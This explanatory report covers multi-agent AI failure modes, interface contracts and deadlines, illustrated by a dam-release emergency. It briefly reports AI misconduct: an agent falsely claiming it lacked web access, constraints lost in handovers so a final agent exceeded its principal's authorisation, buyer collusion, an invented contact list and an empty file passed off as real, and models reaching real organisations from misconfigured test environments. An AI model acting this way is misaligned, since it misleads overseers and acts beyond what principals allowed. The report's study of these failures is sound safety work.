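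The researchers found 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and delegating to partners, keeping a shared picture of the facts, verifying claims, and acting within the limits of the principal (the person or organisation an agent works for). Some modes, such as delegating work and then failing to use the reply, resemble those in MAST, while others come from the separation itself.

Agents often contacted nobody, although they had a directory of available partners. Whether they contacted anyone depended largely on how the task was worded. They usually asked for a missing document when the task named the partner that held it, but often didn't when they had to discover the gap themselves. One legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" although a partner it had never contacted had the report. In the dam case, a plan might include the line "no data available for the eastern tributary"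 while the neighbouring district's agent holds a full set of readings.

Lead agents in larger teams were also more likely to file their final result before their partners had replied. New specialists sometimes disrupted a working division of labor when they joined. These problems occurred with current models, so the older findings on team size are harder to dismiss as out of date.

No agent in the collection checked a partner's factual claim against its source. Sometimes this was impossible because the source was private. But agents also accepted false claims that a simple test would have exposed. For example, an agent whose browser tool was disabled reported that it had no access to the web, although it could still fetch pages with a script. The others believed it, and no agent tried to reach the web again.

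This looks like the opposite of the problem in CooperBench, where agents ignored what their partners told them. Agents may be able to remedy both problems by attaching evidence to their claims, such as the text of a changed function or the error from a failed download. Their partners would then have less reason to ignore the claims or accept them blindly.

All three taxonomies include weak checking, but in different places. Cemri and colleagues mostly find a failure to inspect the finished result. Pitre and colleagues find weak checking in the middle of a discussion, when agents ignore a correction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues find it at each boundary between agents. A single checking agent at the end of the dam plan would therefore address only part of the problem.

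None of the catalogues gives the probability that a new team will fail. The researchers chose the tasks and the teams, so a type of failure that is common in their records may be rare in an emergency. The catalogues are more useful as lists of failures to try to provoke in a rehearsal.

### Acceptable agents in an unacceptable team

A team can also break a rule none of its members set out to break. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that limits often changed as work passed between agents. A price ceiling might disappear, or a requirement for approval might become narrower, and the last agent would then do something the principal had never authorised. Suppose the duty officer allows a release of up to 400 cubic metres per second, but only after she has confirmed that the campsite is empty. The orchestrator summarises this as "maximum 400", and the scheduling agent plans a release of 390. The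 scheduling agent has followed its instructions, so testing it alone would reveal nothing wrong.

Some misconduct requires several agents. In the market scenarios, the researchers list buyer collusion as a failure that appears only in larger groups, and a buying agent tested alone has no one to collude with. Agents in the dam case have less motive for such misconduct, but two districts' agents might each protect their own residents by sending traffic or water towards the other district.

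An overall score can hide such failures. The researchers therefore scored each run on what happened in the environment, whether the final product was correct, and how each agent behaved towards its principal. A team could deliver a correct document and still have leaked confidential information. They conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol or some other mechanism checks the claims. That is probably too strong as a general law, since some errors do no harm and agents occasionally notice their partners' errors, but it is a reasonable assumption for a plan in which every part has to be right.

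These observations do not measure how often a team behaves worse than a single agent would on the same job. To measure that, researchers would have to give both the same job and score their conduct as well as the result.

### When to use one agent

One agent is usually more reliable if it can see all the information, has permission to take every step, and can finish in time, especially if each step depends on the last. The Minecraft results are the clearest evidence for this. A team is easier to justify when the parts can proceed separately, or when no single agent can have all the access it needs. For example, if the road closures are stored in another agency's private system, the authority has to involve that agency's agent or staff.

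A simple calculation can help with the cases in between. Suppose one agent would complete the whole plan correctly 70% of the time. Five specialists would each do their own part correctly 95% of the time, and each of the four handovers between them preserves everything that matters 98% of the time. By the product rule, the team succeeds

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ = 71.4%

of the time, slightly more often than the single agent. If the handovers are only 97% reliable, the team's figure falls to 68.5% and the single agent is better. The authority may have estimates for the 70% and the 95%, because suppliers test agents on whole jobs. It almost certainly has none for the handovers.

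A single agent may run out of room for all the material, and it has no other agent to catch its mistakes. But the authority can add a checker without dividing the main work. One agent could forecast the flow and set the release schedule, since the schedule depends closely on the forecast. A checker built on a different model, with direct access to the gauge data, could then review the result. Meanwhile, several agents could plan evacuation routes for separate districts, as long as someone decides which districts may use the bridge.

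## Mismatched interfaces and assumptions

No supplier can give the river authority a failure rate for a handover, because a handover depends on two components. The components have to agree on their interface, but they can disagree on any of its four parts: format, meaning, timing and authority.

| Agreement | What both sides must settle | A mismatch in the dam case |
|---|---|---|
| Format | How a message is laid out | The forecasting agent writes a flow as "1.250,5", but the scheduling agent's software accepts only "1250.5" |
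| Meaning | What the contents refer to | The forecasting agent gives the time of the peak in universal time, and the routing agent reads it as local time |
| Timing | When messages come and how long they stay valid | The forecasting agent writes every 30 minutes, but the scheduling agent takes ten minutes of silence as a crash and goes back to an old forecast |
| Authority | Who may decide, and whose message counts as an order | The orchestrator treats the checking agent's "pass" as permission to send the evacuation orders, which the duty officer expects to sign first |

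Suppose the forecast puts the river's peak at 18:00 universal time, and local time is three hours behind. The water will peak at 15:00 local time, but the routing agent plans as if it had until 18:00 local time, a three-hour error in a job with a six-hour limit.

### Why wrong formats stop a system and wrong meanings pass through

A program can check a message's format without any information about rivers. If "1.250,5" breaks its rules for numbers, it rejects the message and somebody finds out at once, so a format error usually causes a delay. The same check accepts 18:00 in the wrong time zone, because 18:00 is a valid time in every zone. Such an error of meaning can spoil the plan without anyone noticing, unless a component has separate information about the flood, such as a gauge that shows the water rising earlier than planned.

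Language models weaken this protection because they are good at finding a plausible reading of a faulty message and carrying on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. One study it discusses found that when a user's request lacked a value that a tool required, models tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. This turns a gap in the format into an error of meaning, because the resulting call is correctly formatted but has the wrong content.

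A form with fixed fields can expose missing information that an agent would otherwise fill in with assumptions. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the departure airport field is visibly empty, and the booking agent stops and asks. This works only if the agent, or the software around it, treats an empty field as a reason to stop, because a model that is free to fill the field could still guess.

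### Architectural mismatch

Some assumptions never appear in a message, because they concern the structure of the whole system. Developers who build a reusable part make assumptions about what will surround it, such as which program is in charge or whether other parts run at the same time. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) gave that name to a conflict between these assumptions. Developers almost never write them down, so it is very hard to compare them before putting the parts together.

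The three researchers encountered the problem at Carnegie Mellon University while building Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software engineers. They wanted to reuse four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, and two mechanisms through which programs communicate. They carefully chose parts that were written in C or C++, had source code available, and had each been used in several projects. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. The first version was also slow, taking several minutes to save a diagram of about 20 objects.

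The worst problems came from conflicting assumptions about the system. Three of the four parts had their own event loop, the central cycle in which a program waits for something to happen and then decides what to run. Each loop worked well in its own program, but none was compatible with the others. The database treated any simultaneous work by two tools as a conflict and locked one of them out. But Aesop's tools were meant to delegate work to each other, so this could have left them waiting for each other for ever. The team had to write its own software to manage access to the database.

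Both problems have counterparts among agents. Two suppliers may each have built an agent designed to direct the others. A forecasting agent designed to serve one client at a time may lock the shared plan while it works, even when the routing agent needs to change the plan.

Aesop is a single case, described by the people who had trouble building it. They concede that they may simply have been poor builders, though they doubt it. In 2009 Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom published a follow-up article whose nearly identical title called reuse "still so hard". Today a coding agent could probably write much of Aesop's translation software in an afternoon, which is an advantage for assembled systems, but it can translate between two assumptions only after noticing that they differ.

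### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-documented error of meaning destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that disappeared on 23 September 1999 as it was entering orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the craft from Denver, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. Within days, JPL announced in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* that one team had used English units and the other had used metric units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how this mismatch caused the loss.

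The orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its solar array gradually built up spin in the wheels, so small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to estimate the craft's path.

The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote values in pound-force-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. If a firing produced a push of 10 pound-force-seconds, the file contained the number 10, which the navigators' software read as 10 newton-seconds instead of the true 44.5.

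The file also had format errors, which kept it out of use for the first four months of the flight. During that time the navigators relied on emails about when the thrusters were firing. Engineers had repaired the format by April 1999, and the navigators then began using the file with its units still wrong. Within a week they could tell that it understated the pushes, but they did not find out why. Their tracking measured motion only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to it.

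Unstated assumptions made the error worse and harder to find. The navigators thought the craft was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical solar arrays. The new craft's array was asymmetrical, so its thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the craft around once a day to cancel the effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators also learned only long after launch that the craft calculated its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. Comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

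The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 kilometres. The craft could survive down to about 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had prepared one. Later calculations with the right units put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

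The specification was correct, so a written agreement was not enough to prevent the error. NASA found no evidence that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end. Running one firing of known size through the whole chain would have produced a result that was wrong by a factor of 4.45.

### A false assumption about isolation

A more recent mismatch concerned the isolation of test environments. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had reached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, some of them dating back to April, because the test environments were misconfigured. The evaluations relied on the false assumption that nothing a model did inside the environment could affect anything outside it.

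This is a large-scale error of meaning. A network request has the same format whether it goes to a practice machine or a real one, so a format check can't reveal that nothing separates the two. An agent instructed to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise may have no reason to hold back. The river authority would face the same danger in a rehearsal if its agents' practice messages went to the real gate controls. An engineer could first try to send a harmless message out of the practice system, and start the rehearsal only if the message fails to arrive.

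### When every agent is right and the plan is wrong

In all these cases, someone had the missing fact. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, asks when a team must fail even though every member acts correctly on what it can see. The paper distinguishes failures caused by a fact the team lacks from failures caused by members' pieces that do not fit together.

For missing facts it gives an exact condition. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation x, and let y be everything the agent can see. Several situations may look like y. The agent can be sure of acting correctly if and only if, for every possible y, at least one action is valid in all the situations that look like y:

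⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x that look like y.

An ambiguous message prevents an agent from acting reliably only when no single action is valid under every reading. Suppose the scheduling agent reads "peak at 18:00" with no time zone, and the gates must open exactly one hour before the peak. They should open at 14:00 local time if the peak is given in UTC, and at 17:00 if it is given in local time. The agent can't tell which case it is in, and no opening time is valid in both, so no rule for choosing can be right in both. But if any opening from noon until an hour before the peak would do, 13:00 is valid either way and the agent doesn't need to know the zone.

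Better reasoning cannot make up for a missing fact, because an agent can reason only from the information it has. Discussion doesn't help either if none of the agents has the fact. If k situations look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, no method can guarantee a chance of success above 1/k. In the time-zone example, k is 2, and adding one character to mark the zone would solve the problem.

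The limit of 1/k applies to guarantees, not averages. An agent that knows most forecasting services use universal time will be right more than half the time if it assumes universal time. Reasoning can also help an agent notice that something is missing and ask for it. Heng acknowledges that the underlying idea is old in computer science. The paper adds the exact condition for valid actions and applies it to teams of agents.

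The parts of a plan can conflict even when no agent lacks a fact. Suppose a crew must open a dam's gates in the hour it arrives, the crew can reach the dam only with the last evacuation convoy, and the water must not be released in the same hour as that convoy. Any two of these conditions can be met together, but all three cannot. If three agents each check a different condition, each will find that its own condition can be met.

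According to a result Heng takes from database theory, such pairwise checks are sufficient when the overlaps between agents form a tree, with no loops. A chain of five stages is a tree, but it gains a loop if the routing agent also sends the scheduling agent a list of roads that must stay dry. An orchestrator can turn the loop back into a tree, but only if it holds all the shared facts and not just summaries of them.

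### Hidden events and shared limits

In one of Heng's ten studies, GPT-6 Sol read 40 logs of 60 events each, in which three teams changed, reverted and reapplied one setting, and had to name the version now in force. The model was right every time when it could see the whole log. With the last event hidden, three answers were equally possible, and it was right on 12, 17 and 14 logs at low, medium and high reasoning effort, where chance would give about 13. Adding a second agent to verify the answer gave 13, and so did a vote among five answers (out of 39 logs). Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

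Nothing in the logs could have revealed the hidden event, so scores near chance were expected. When the model had to guess, its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, a drop that a harness could use as a signal to stop. In a follow-up with 80 new logs, Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most six right, far fewer than chance would give. It had assumed in 76 of the 80 that the hidden event changed nothing, so an agent that habitually fills gaps with the same assumption can be wrong almost every time.

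Another study gave teams of agents a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams broke it in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands per run. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell to 29, but four of five teams still broke the limit. When the harness blocked the 21st command, no team could break the limit, and the work was not noticeably worse. Giving the two agents that ran commands separate quotas of 14 and 6 also worked.

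The teams that saw the live count had all the information they needed, so a more disciplined model might well have stopped at 20. But discipline is not enough if two agents read the total at the same moment and then act. At the dam, for example, two agents might each control a gate above a channel that can take 500 cubic metres per second. If each proposes to release 300, either release is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the channel's capacity. Some component therefore has to receive every request and be able to refuse it.

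That component has to track the quantity the task is graded on. In an earlier trial, Heng's safeguard itself had an interface error. It tracked a different quantity and made no difference to the results.

Errors also arose when the matches between databases formed loops. Each agent matched terms between only one pair of databases, and in 9 of 40 tasks the merged result treated two different things as the same. A check of the whole network found all nine conflicts, none of which had appeared when each pair was checked separately. Repair was less precise than detection, since the agents removed 47 links to resolve the nine conflicts. A single agent that saw all the databases left no conflicts, which supports giving closely connected work to one agent where possible.

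A correct change can also be reversed after an agent makes it. In a simulated telephone company, Heng secretly reversed changes that an agent had already made. Agents whose actions were checked only at the time of the call treated the job as done and scored 0.07 out of 1. When a monitor sent one notice that the change no longer held, they redid it and scored 1.00. A gate that opens on command and then slips shut needs the same kind of monitor. Information can also become outdated while an agent is still planning.

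These are small studies by one researcher, who built most of the failures into the tasks. They are good evidence of what happens when a fact is missing or no part of the system is responsible for a limit, but not of how often this happens. The closest figure to a naturally occurring rate comes from public data on matched databases, where 23 of 45 networks contained conflicts that could not be found by checking any single pair.

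### What the agent protocols settle

The common protocols cover some of the four agreements much better than others. Under the Model Context Protocol, a provider publishes the tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs and their types. Agent2Agent adds job tracking, so one agent can tell whether another is still working, needs more input, has finished, or has failed.

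The protocols therefore largely settle format. They partly settle timing, because the requester can see the state of a job, but a finished forecast need not include an expiry time. They also provide ways to establish who is calling and what that caller may access, but they don't determine whether "release 390" is a suggestion or an order. Most of the meaning, including the unit and the place that "flow" refers to, is left to descriptions that each developer writes freely.

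Davidson and colleagues doubt that a protocol could ever be enough, arguing that nobody can define one in advance for every situation or force other parties' agents to follow it. They therefore tested free conversation, in which two agents mixed up rows and columns. Their argument is right about open environments but too pessimistic for the dam. A standard for flood messages needs to cover only floods, and the authority can refuse messages that don't comply, even if it cannot control the sender.

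The evidence is less clear on how much the choice of format matters to agents. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures, and cite engineers at GitHub who blame unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". But Albayaydh and colleagues report a benchmark in which models made more mistakes in a dedicated tool-calling mode than when they wrote their calls as ordinary text. On tasks with several functions, they averaged about 77.5 wrong call counts in the dedicated mode and 21 in text. The benchmark covers calls to tools, not messages between agents, and newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to test a format with the agents that will use it.

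### When a tool changes

Even a good interface can change after agents have learned to use it. If a river gauge service renames "flow" to "discharge", calls using the old name fail, and the agent can read the new schema and try again. If the service keeps the name but starts reporting flow at the bridge in town instead of at the dam wall, calls still succeed but the forecasts based on them are wrong. A new required field is easier to detect than a change of location, but an agent that notices it may still invent a value.

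The limited evidence fits this picture. In the Princeton reliability tests, most models coped with changes in data format, which an agent can see. But Albayaydh and colleagues list wrong argument values among the recurring errors in tool use, and no schema can catch a wrong value of the right type. They also find that failures generally increase as the toolset grows larger and more varied.

Rules can change as well as tools. Heng ran a simulation, without language models, of 200 purchasing projects whose approval rules changed partway through. A checker that kept its old rules and old information accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. With the new rules but only the old information, it accepted no invalid purchases but blocked 2,618 valid ones, because it lacked the facts needed to confirm that they were allowed. When the software redetermined which facts it needed after each rule change, it made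 neither mistake, and the information it used cost 28% as much as sharing everything.

In the dam case, a new rule might forbid releasing water while a school bus is on the valley road. The scheduling agent would then need the bus's location, which is missing from the data it receives. Checking the version numbers of the existing fields would not reveal the omission, because those fields would not have changed.

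### A written contract

Engineers can state an interface as an assume-guarantee contract. Computer scientists developed the method around 1980 to prove that programs running at the same time would behave correctly together. Under the contract, a component must satisfy a guarantee, G, as long as an assumption, A, holds. If A fails, the contract requires nothing of the component. A contract for the forecasting agent might read as follows.

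| | The agent assumes | The agent guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Each reading has a gauge number, a level and a time | Every field of the forecast is filled, or the agent sends no forecast |
| Meaning | Levels are in metres above the gauge's zero mark | Flow is in cubic metres per second at the dam wall; times are marked as universal |
| Timing | Readings are under 10 minutes old; news of a gate movement arrives within 5 minutes | A new version comes every 30 minutes, even if nothing has changed |
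| Authority | Only the duty officer can order a gate to move | The forecast is advice and never starts a release |
| Failure | At least four of the six gauges work | If any assumption fails, the agent names it and withdraws its latest forecast |

Two components fit if everything each assumes about the other follows from what the other guarantees. If the scheduling agent's contract assumes a flow measured at the bridge, or an update every ten minutes, and the other agent's contract doesn't guarantee it, an engineer can find the mismatch by comparing the two contracts before either agent runs.

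Circular dependencies between contracts need some care. The forecast depends on gate movements, which depend on the schedule, which depends on the forecast. If each contract assumes that the others hold, all three can fail together without any agent having broken its promise. Version numbers solve this by putting the promises in order, so that forecast 3 relies only on schedule 2, which relied only on forecast 2.

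A typed handoff lets software enforce part of a contract. The harness gives "flow at the dam wall" and "flow at the bridge" different types, and rejects a message that uses one where the receiver needs the other. But the harness checks only the labels, so it misses a value that has the wrong label. The Mars Climate Orbiter's ground program calculated its numbers in pound-force-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. If the program had labelled those numbers as newton-seconds, a type check would have passed them. To catch this kind of error, someone also has to send through a case with a known answer and compare the result.

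### Assumptions that nobody lists

One objection to contracts is that no one can list every assumption, because some seem too obvious to mention. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When asked to look up the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Few engineers would have thought to list the assumption that a file with this name has something in it.

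Heng's method for choosing which facts to share has the same limit. It can only show that the chosen facts are sufficient for situations somebody has described, and an event like the dam release might create one that nobody thought of.

A contract can be useful without being complete. Documenting assumptions does not eliminate mismatches, as Garlan and colleagues concede, but it lets designers find some of them early, when they are easier to fix. One line in each part's documentation about which program runs the main loop could have warned the Aesop team before it started. Units, time zones, places of measurement and the right to give orders come up in almost every handover, so a short standard list would cover a good deal.

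Components can make the remaining assumptions visible as they work. Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received. If the routing agent has to write "peak at 18:00 local time, three hours after the evacuation ends", the forecasting agent or the duty officer can object. They also suggest recording where each shared file came from, which would have distinguished the empty contact list from a real one. Engineers can look for further assumptions by feeding in deliberate errors, a method called fault injection.

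A contract should also state what happens outside its limits. In Heng's simulation, a purchasing freeze took effect in 50 projects, but none of the available facts showed whether it was on. The software reported the question as unresolved and approved nothing. That default is sensible for purchases, but at the dam the water keeps rising while everyone waits, so an unresolved question has to go to someone who can find the missing fact or decide without it.

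## Planning against a deadline

The reservoir keeps filling while the river authority's agents work, so a good plan that is ready after seven hours is useless. Time pressure means that an answer loses value if it comes too late. The loss can be sudden, as when the gates must open before the water reaches the top of the dam, or gradual, as when each minute's delay in sending the evacuation orders leaves residents one minute less to get out.

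Time pressure and difficulty are different things. An agent with two seconds to convert a gauge reading into a flow is under time pressure even though the conversion is easy, while choosing which bank of the river to flood is hard even with a month to decide. But agents usually take longer over hard problems, so a deadline tends to cut them off when more thought would help most.

### The value of a plan that may be late

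If a late plan is worth nothing, the expected value of planning is

P × V,

where P is the chance that the plan arrives in time and V is its expected value if it does. If the authority carries out a fallback plan of value F whenever the main plan is late, the expected value is

P × V + (1 − P) × F.

V must be the average value of the plans that arrive in time, not of all plans. A supplier is more likely to report how often its agent is on time and, separately, how good its answers are. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, show why multiplying those two figures can mislead. Suppose that answers are better than the fallback by 0.2 on average, and that half of them arrive in time. The product predicts a gain of 0.1. But if the punctual answers gain 0.05 and the late ones would have gained 0.35, the real gain is only 0.025. When every answer is usable, the prediction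 is too high by

t(1 − t)(late gain − punctual gain),

where t is the share that arrives in time. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075.

### Thinking longer or acting now

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a program that can stop at any moment and give a usable answer, which generally improves the longer the program runs. For example, a route planner can start with a route known to be passable and keep looking for faster ones, instead of comparing every route before it gives an answer.

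An agent should keep planning only if it expects the improvement to outweigh the harm from the delay. Suppose a release plan is worth 80 after 30 minutes of work, with a 95% chance of being on time, and 90 after an hour, with an 80% chance. If a late plan is worth nothing, the expected values are 76 and 72, so the agent should stop after 30 minutes. But if the agent has already delivered the 30-minute plan, and the authority can use it whenever the longer one is late, the agent should continue. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88, compared with 80 for stopping.

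Many planning programs must be given a time limit before they start. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn such a program into an anytime algorithm by running it repeatedly and doubling the limit each time. If the limits are 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes and the authority has to act after 149 minutes, the last run is one minute short of finishing, but the plan from the 40-minute run is ready. At worst, the program will have spent about a quarter of the elapsed time on the best finished plan. The method works only if the planner keeps to its limits, which language models often fail to do.

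### Games that don't pause

Most tests of agents pause the environment while the model reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that keep running during that time. In Freeway the agent crosses a road between moving cars, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a scripted partner. The game advances one step each time the model produces a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words). If the agent has not chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

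The researchers compared three designs. A reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and moved at every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which could reason across several steps before producing a series of moves. AgileThinker combined the two designs. One model planned without interruption, and near the end of each step the other read the unfinished reasoning and the current state of the game, then chose a move. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score.

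| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (least pressure) | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 (most pressure) | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

On equally difficult games, the planning agent did much better than the reactive one with 16,000 tokens per step and much worse with 8,000. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

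Planning agents failed largely because their plans were out of date. In one game of Snake, the agent crashed into a wall because the snake had moved while the model was reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short did not help. R1 scored an average of 0.01 when cut off at 4,000 tokens, because an interrupted answer usually contained no move. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a built-in setting for the length of its reasoning, but it often exceeded the limit.

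AgileThinker runs two models, but extra computing explains little of its advantage. When the two models had to share the same computing capacity, its average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. A bigger obstacle for an assembled system is that the fast model has to read the planner's unfinished reasoning, which commercial suppliers often keep private. A Gemini version tested in Freeway, where the fast model received only finished plans, scored 0.26 under the most time pressure, compared with 0.05 for planning alone and 0.12 for reacting alone. With 16,000 tokens or more per step, it was no better than planning alone.

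The main experiments used DeepSeek models from 2025, and current models may well be faster. But the time pressure in the experiments was not extreme compared with the dam emergency. When Wen and colleagues repeated the games in real time, generating 8,000 tokens took about six minutes, so a six-hour emergency would leave time for only 60 such steps.

### When the best answers come late

Barazandeh and colleagues gave models simulated laboratory decisions with a known best answer. In each decision, the model had to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejected the sample if the answer was late. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 in a fast mode, which answers directly, and in a thinking mode, which can reason first. The table shows results for 1,200 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline. Gains are relative to rejecting every sample.

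| | Fast | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain if late answers counted | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Share of answers in time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain of punctual answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Gain after replacing late answers with the fallback | 0.048 | 0.023 |

Thinking was about three times as valuable as answering directly when time didn't matter, but half as valuable with the deadline. Of the thinking answers that arrived in time, 96% contained no reasoning, so the deadline removed nearly all the answers that justified using this mode. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new decisions, late thinking answers were again more valuable, but thinking came out slightly ahead of answering directly, by a margin that could be chance. The overestimate therefore seems more dependable than the ranking of the two modes.

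The fallback for late answers also matters. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted every sample whose answer was late, multiplying the two averages underestimated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds. A supplier therefore can't tell how much its agent's reasoning helps without knowing what happens after a late answer.

Whether an answer meets its deadline also depends on when the clock starts. In a laboratory, the deadline runs from the moment a measurement is available, but suppliers usually time an answer from the request. In one experiment, the software took a median of 4.6 seconds to prepare and space out its requests, so at least 96.5% of answers in both modes missed a 2.1-second deadline regardless of the model's speed. In the dam case, the forecasting agent's deadline should run from the gauge reading rather than the orchestrator's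 message.

A busy server can cause the same problem. When a small model on one processor handled eight requests at once, 79.2% of its answers with thinking enabled met a 45-second deadline. With 56 requests, 1.4% did, even though the server produced three times as much text per second in total. An orchestrator that sends out every subtask at once may therefore make them all late if the agents share a server.

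### Keeping track of the time

An agent can also miss a deadline because it does not act on how little time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The agents had no clock, and each message used up the time a person would need to say it. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time, and in 32% when each message also gave the time remaining. When the limit was on turns instead of time, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so they were able to negotiate.

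A short reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown, even though it didn't state the remaining time. Telling the agents to estimate the remaining time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, but GPT-5 mini's rate fell slightly, from 16.3% to 14.3%. Showing the remaining time made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten model configurations, partly because some configurations almost never reached a deal with or without it.

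These models are no longer current, and the study had no human negotiators for comparison. It still gives the river authority a reason to put the remaining time in every message, since doing so takes almost no effort. But the authority can't assume that agents from different suppliers will respond to this information in the same way.

### Training with the clock running

Agents may miss deadlines partly because developers train them in environments that wait for them to act. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Frogger and Snake that keep moving. They added three techniques one at a time. The table shows the share of the possible reward the model earned in Snake, on the kinds of task it had trained on.

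| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for each move | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game continues while the model reasons | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| The model also receives new observations while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The game also speeds up gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Together, the techniques beat the best method without real-time training by an average of 33% of the reward on familiar kinds of task and 55% on a new kind. The gain is smaller against a method that also trained under a time limit but used a fixed amount of reasoning per move. On the new kind of task, the combined techniques earned an average of 83% of the reward, compared with 61% for that method.

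The two methods failed differently. In Frogger, at 50 tokens per step, the model with the fixed allowance never ran out of time, but it made a fatal wrong move in 75.8% of games. A model trained in a game that waits made no wrong moves, but a car hit it in every game while it was still reasoning. The model with all three techniques lost 19.0% of games through inaction and 11.7% through wrong moves, and won the rest. An authority that records only whether each agent succeeded could not tell which agents need to answer faster and which need to answer more carefully.

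Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple games and measured time in tokens. Their method also needs an environment whose speed the trainer can change, so it can't be used on a real river. A forecasting agent could train on a simulated river, but that would teach it to manage its own time, not to anticipate how long the routing agent will take.

### The Air Force's planning trials

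The US Air Force has compared AI tools with people on planning tasks that resemble a dam release more than these games do. Its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) brought software companies and military staff together in Las Vegas in 2025. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial, with no more mistakes than people made. The table gives the main figures from the next two trials.

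| Trial | Speed | Validity of plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. AI: 10 in about 8 seconds | Officially "on par" with people; a general said that not all AI plans were viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | People: about 19 minutes. AI: under one minute | People: 48% valid. Best AI tool: 97% valid |

All these figures come from the Air Force, which ran the trials and has an interest in their success. One of its research units, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected the data on how operators performed in DASH 2, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

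The reported speed gains for DASH 2 vary. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference from the plan counts and times that Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, spoke of recommendations "16-fold faster". The larger figure compares plans per minute, so it also reflects how many plans the software produced, and extra plans are useful only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad.

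Validity is harder to judge. Claude described the errors in DASH 2 as subtle, such as a sensor that doesn't suit the weather. The Department of War says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%. It also says two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a person checking all 6,000 as they appeared would have 0.6 seconds for each.

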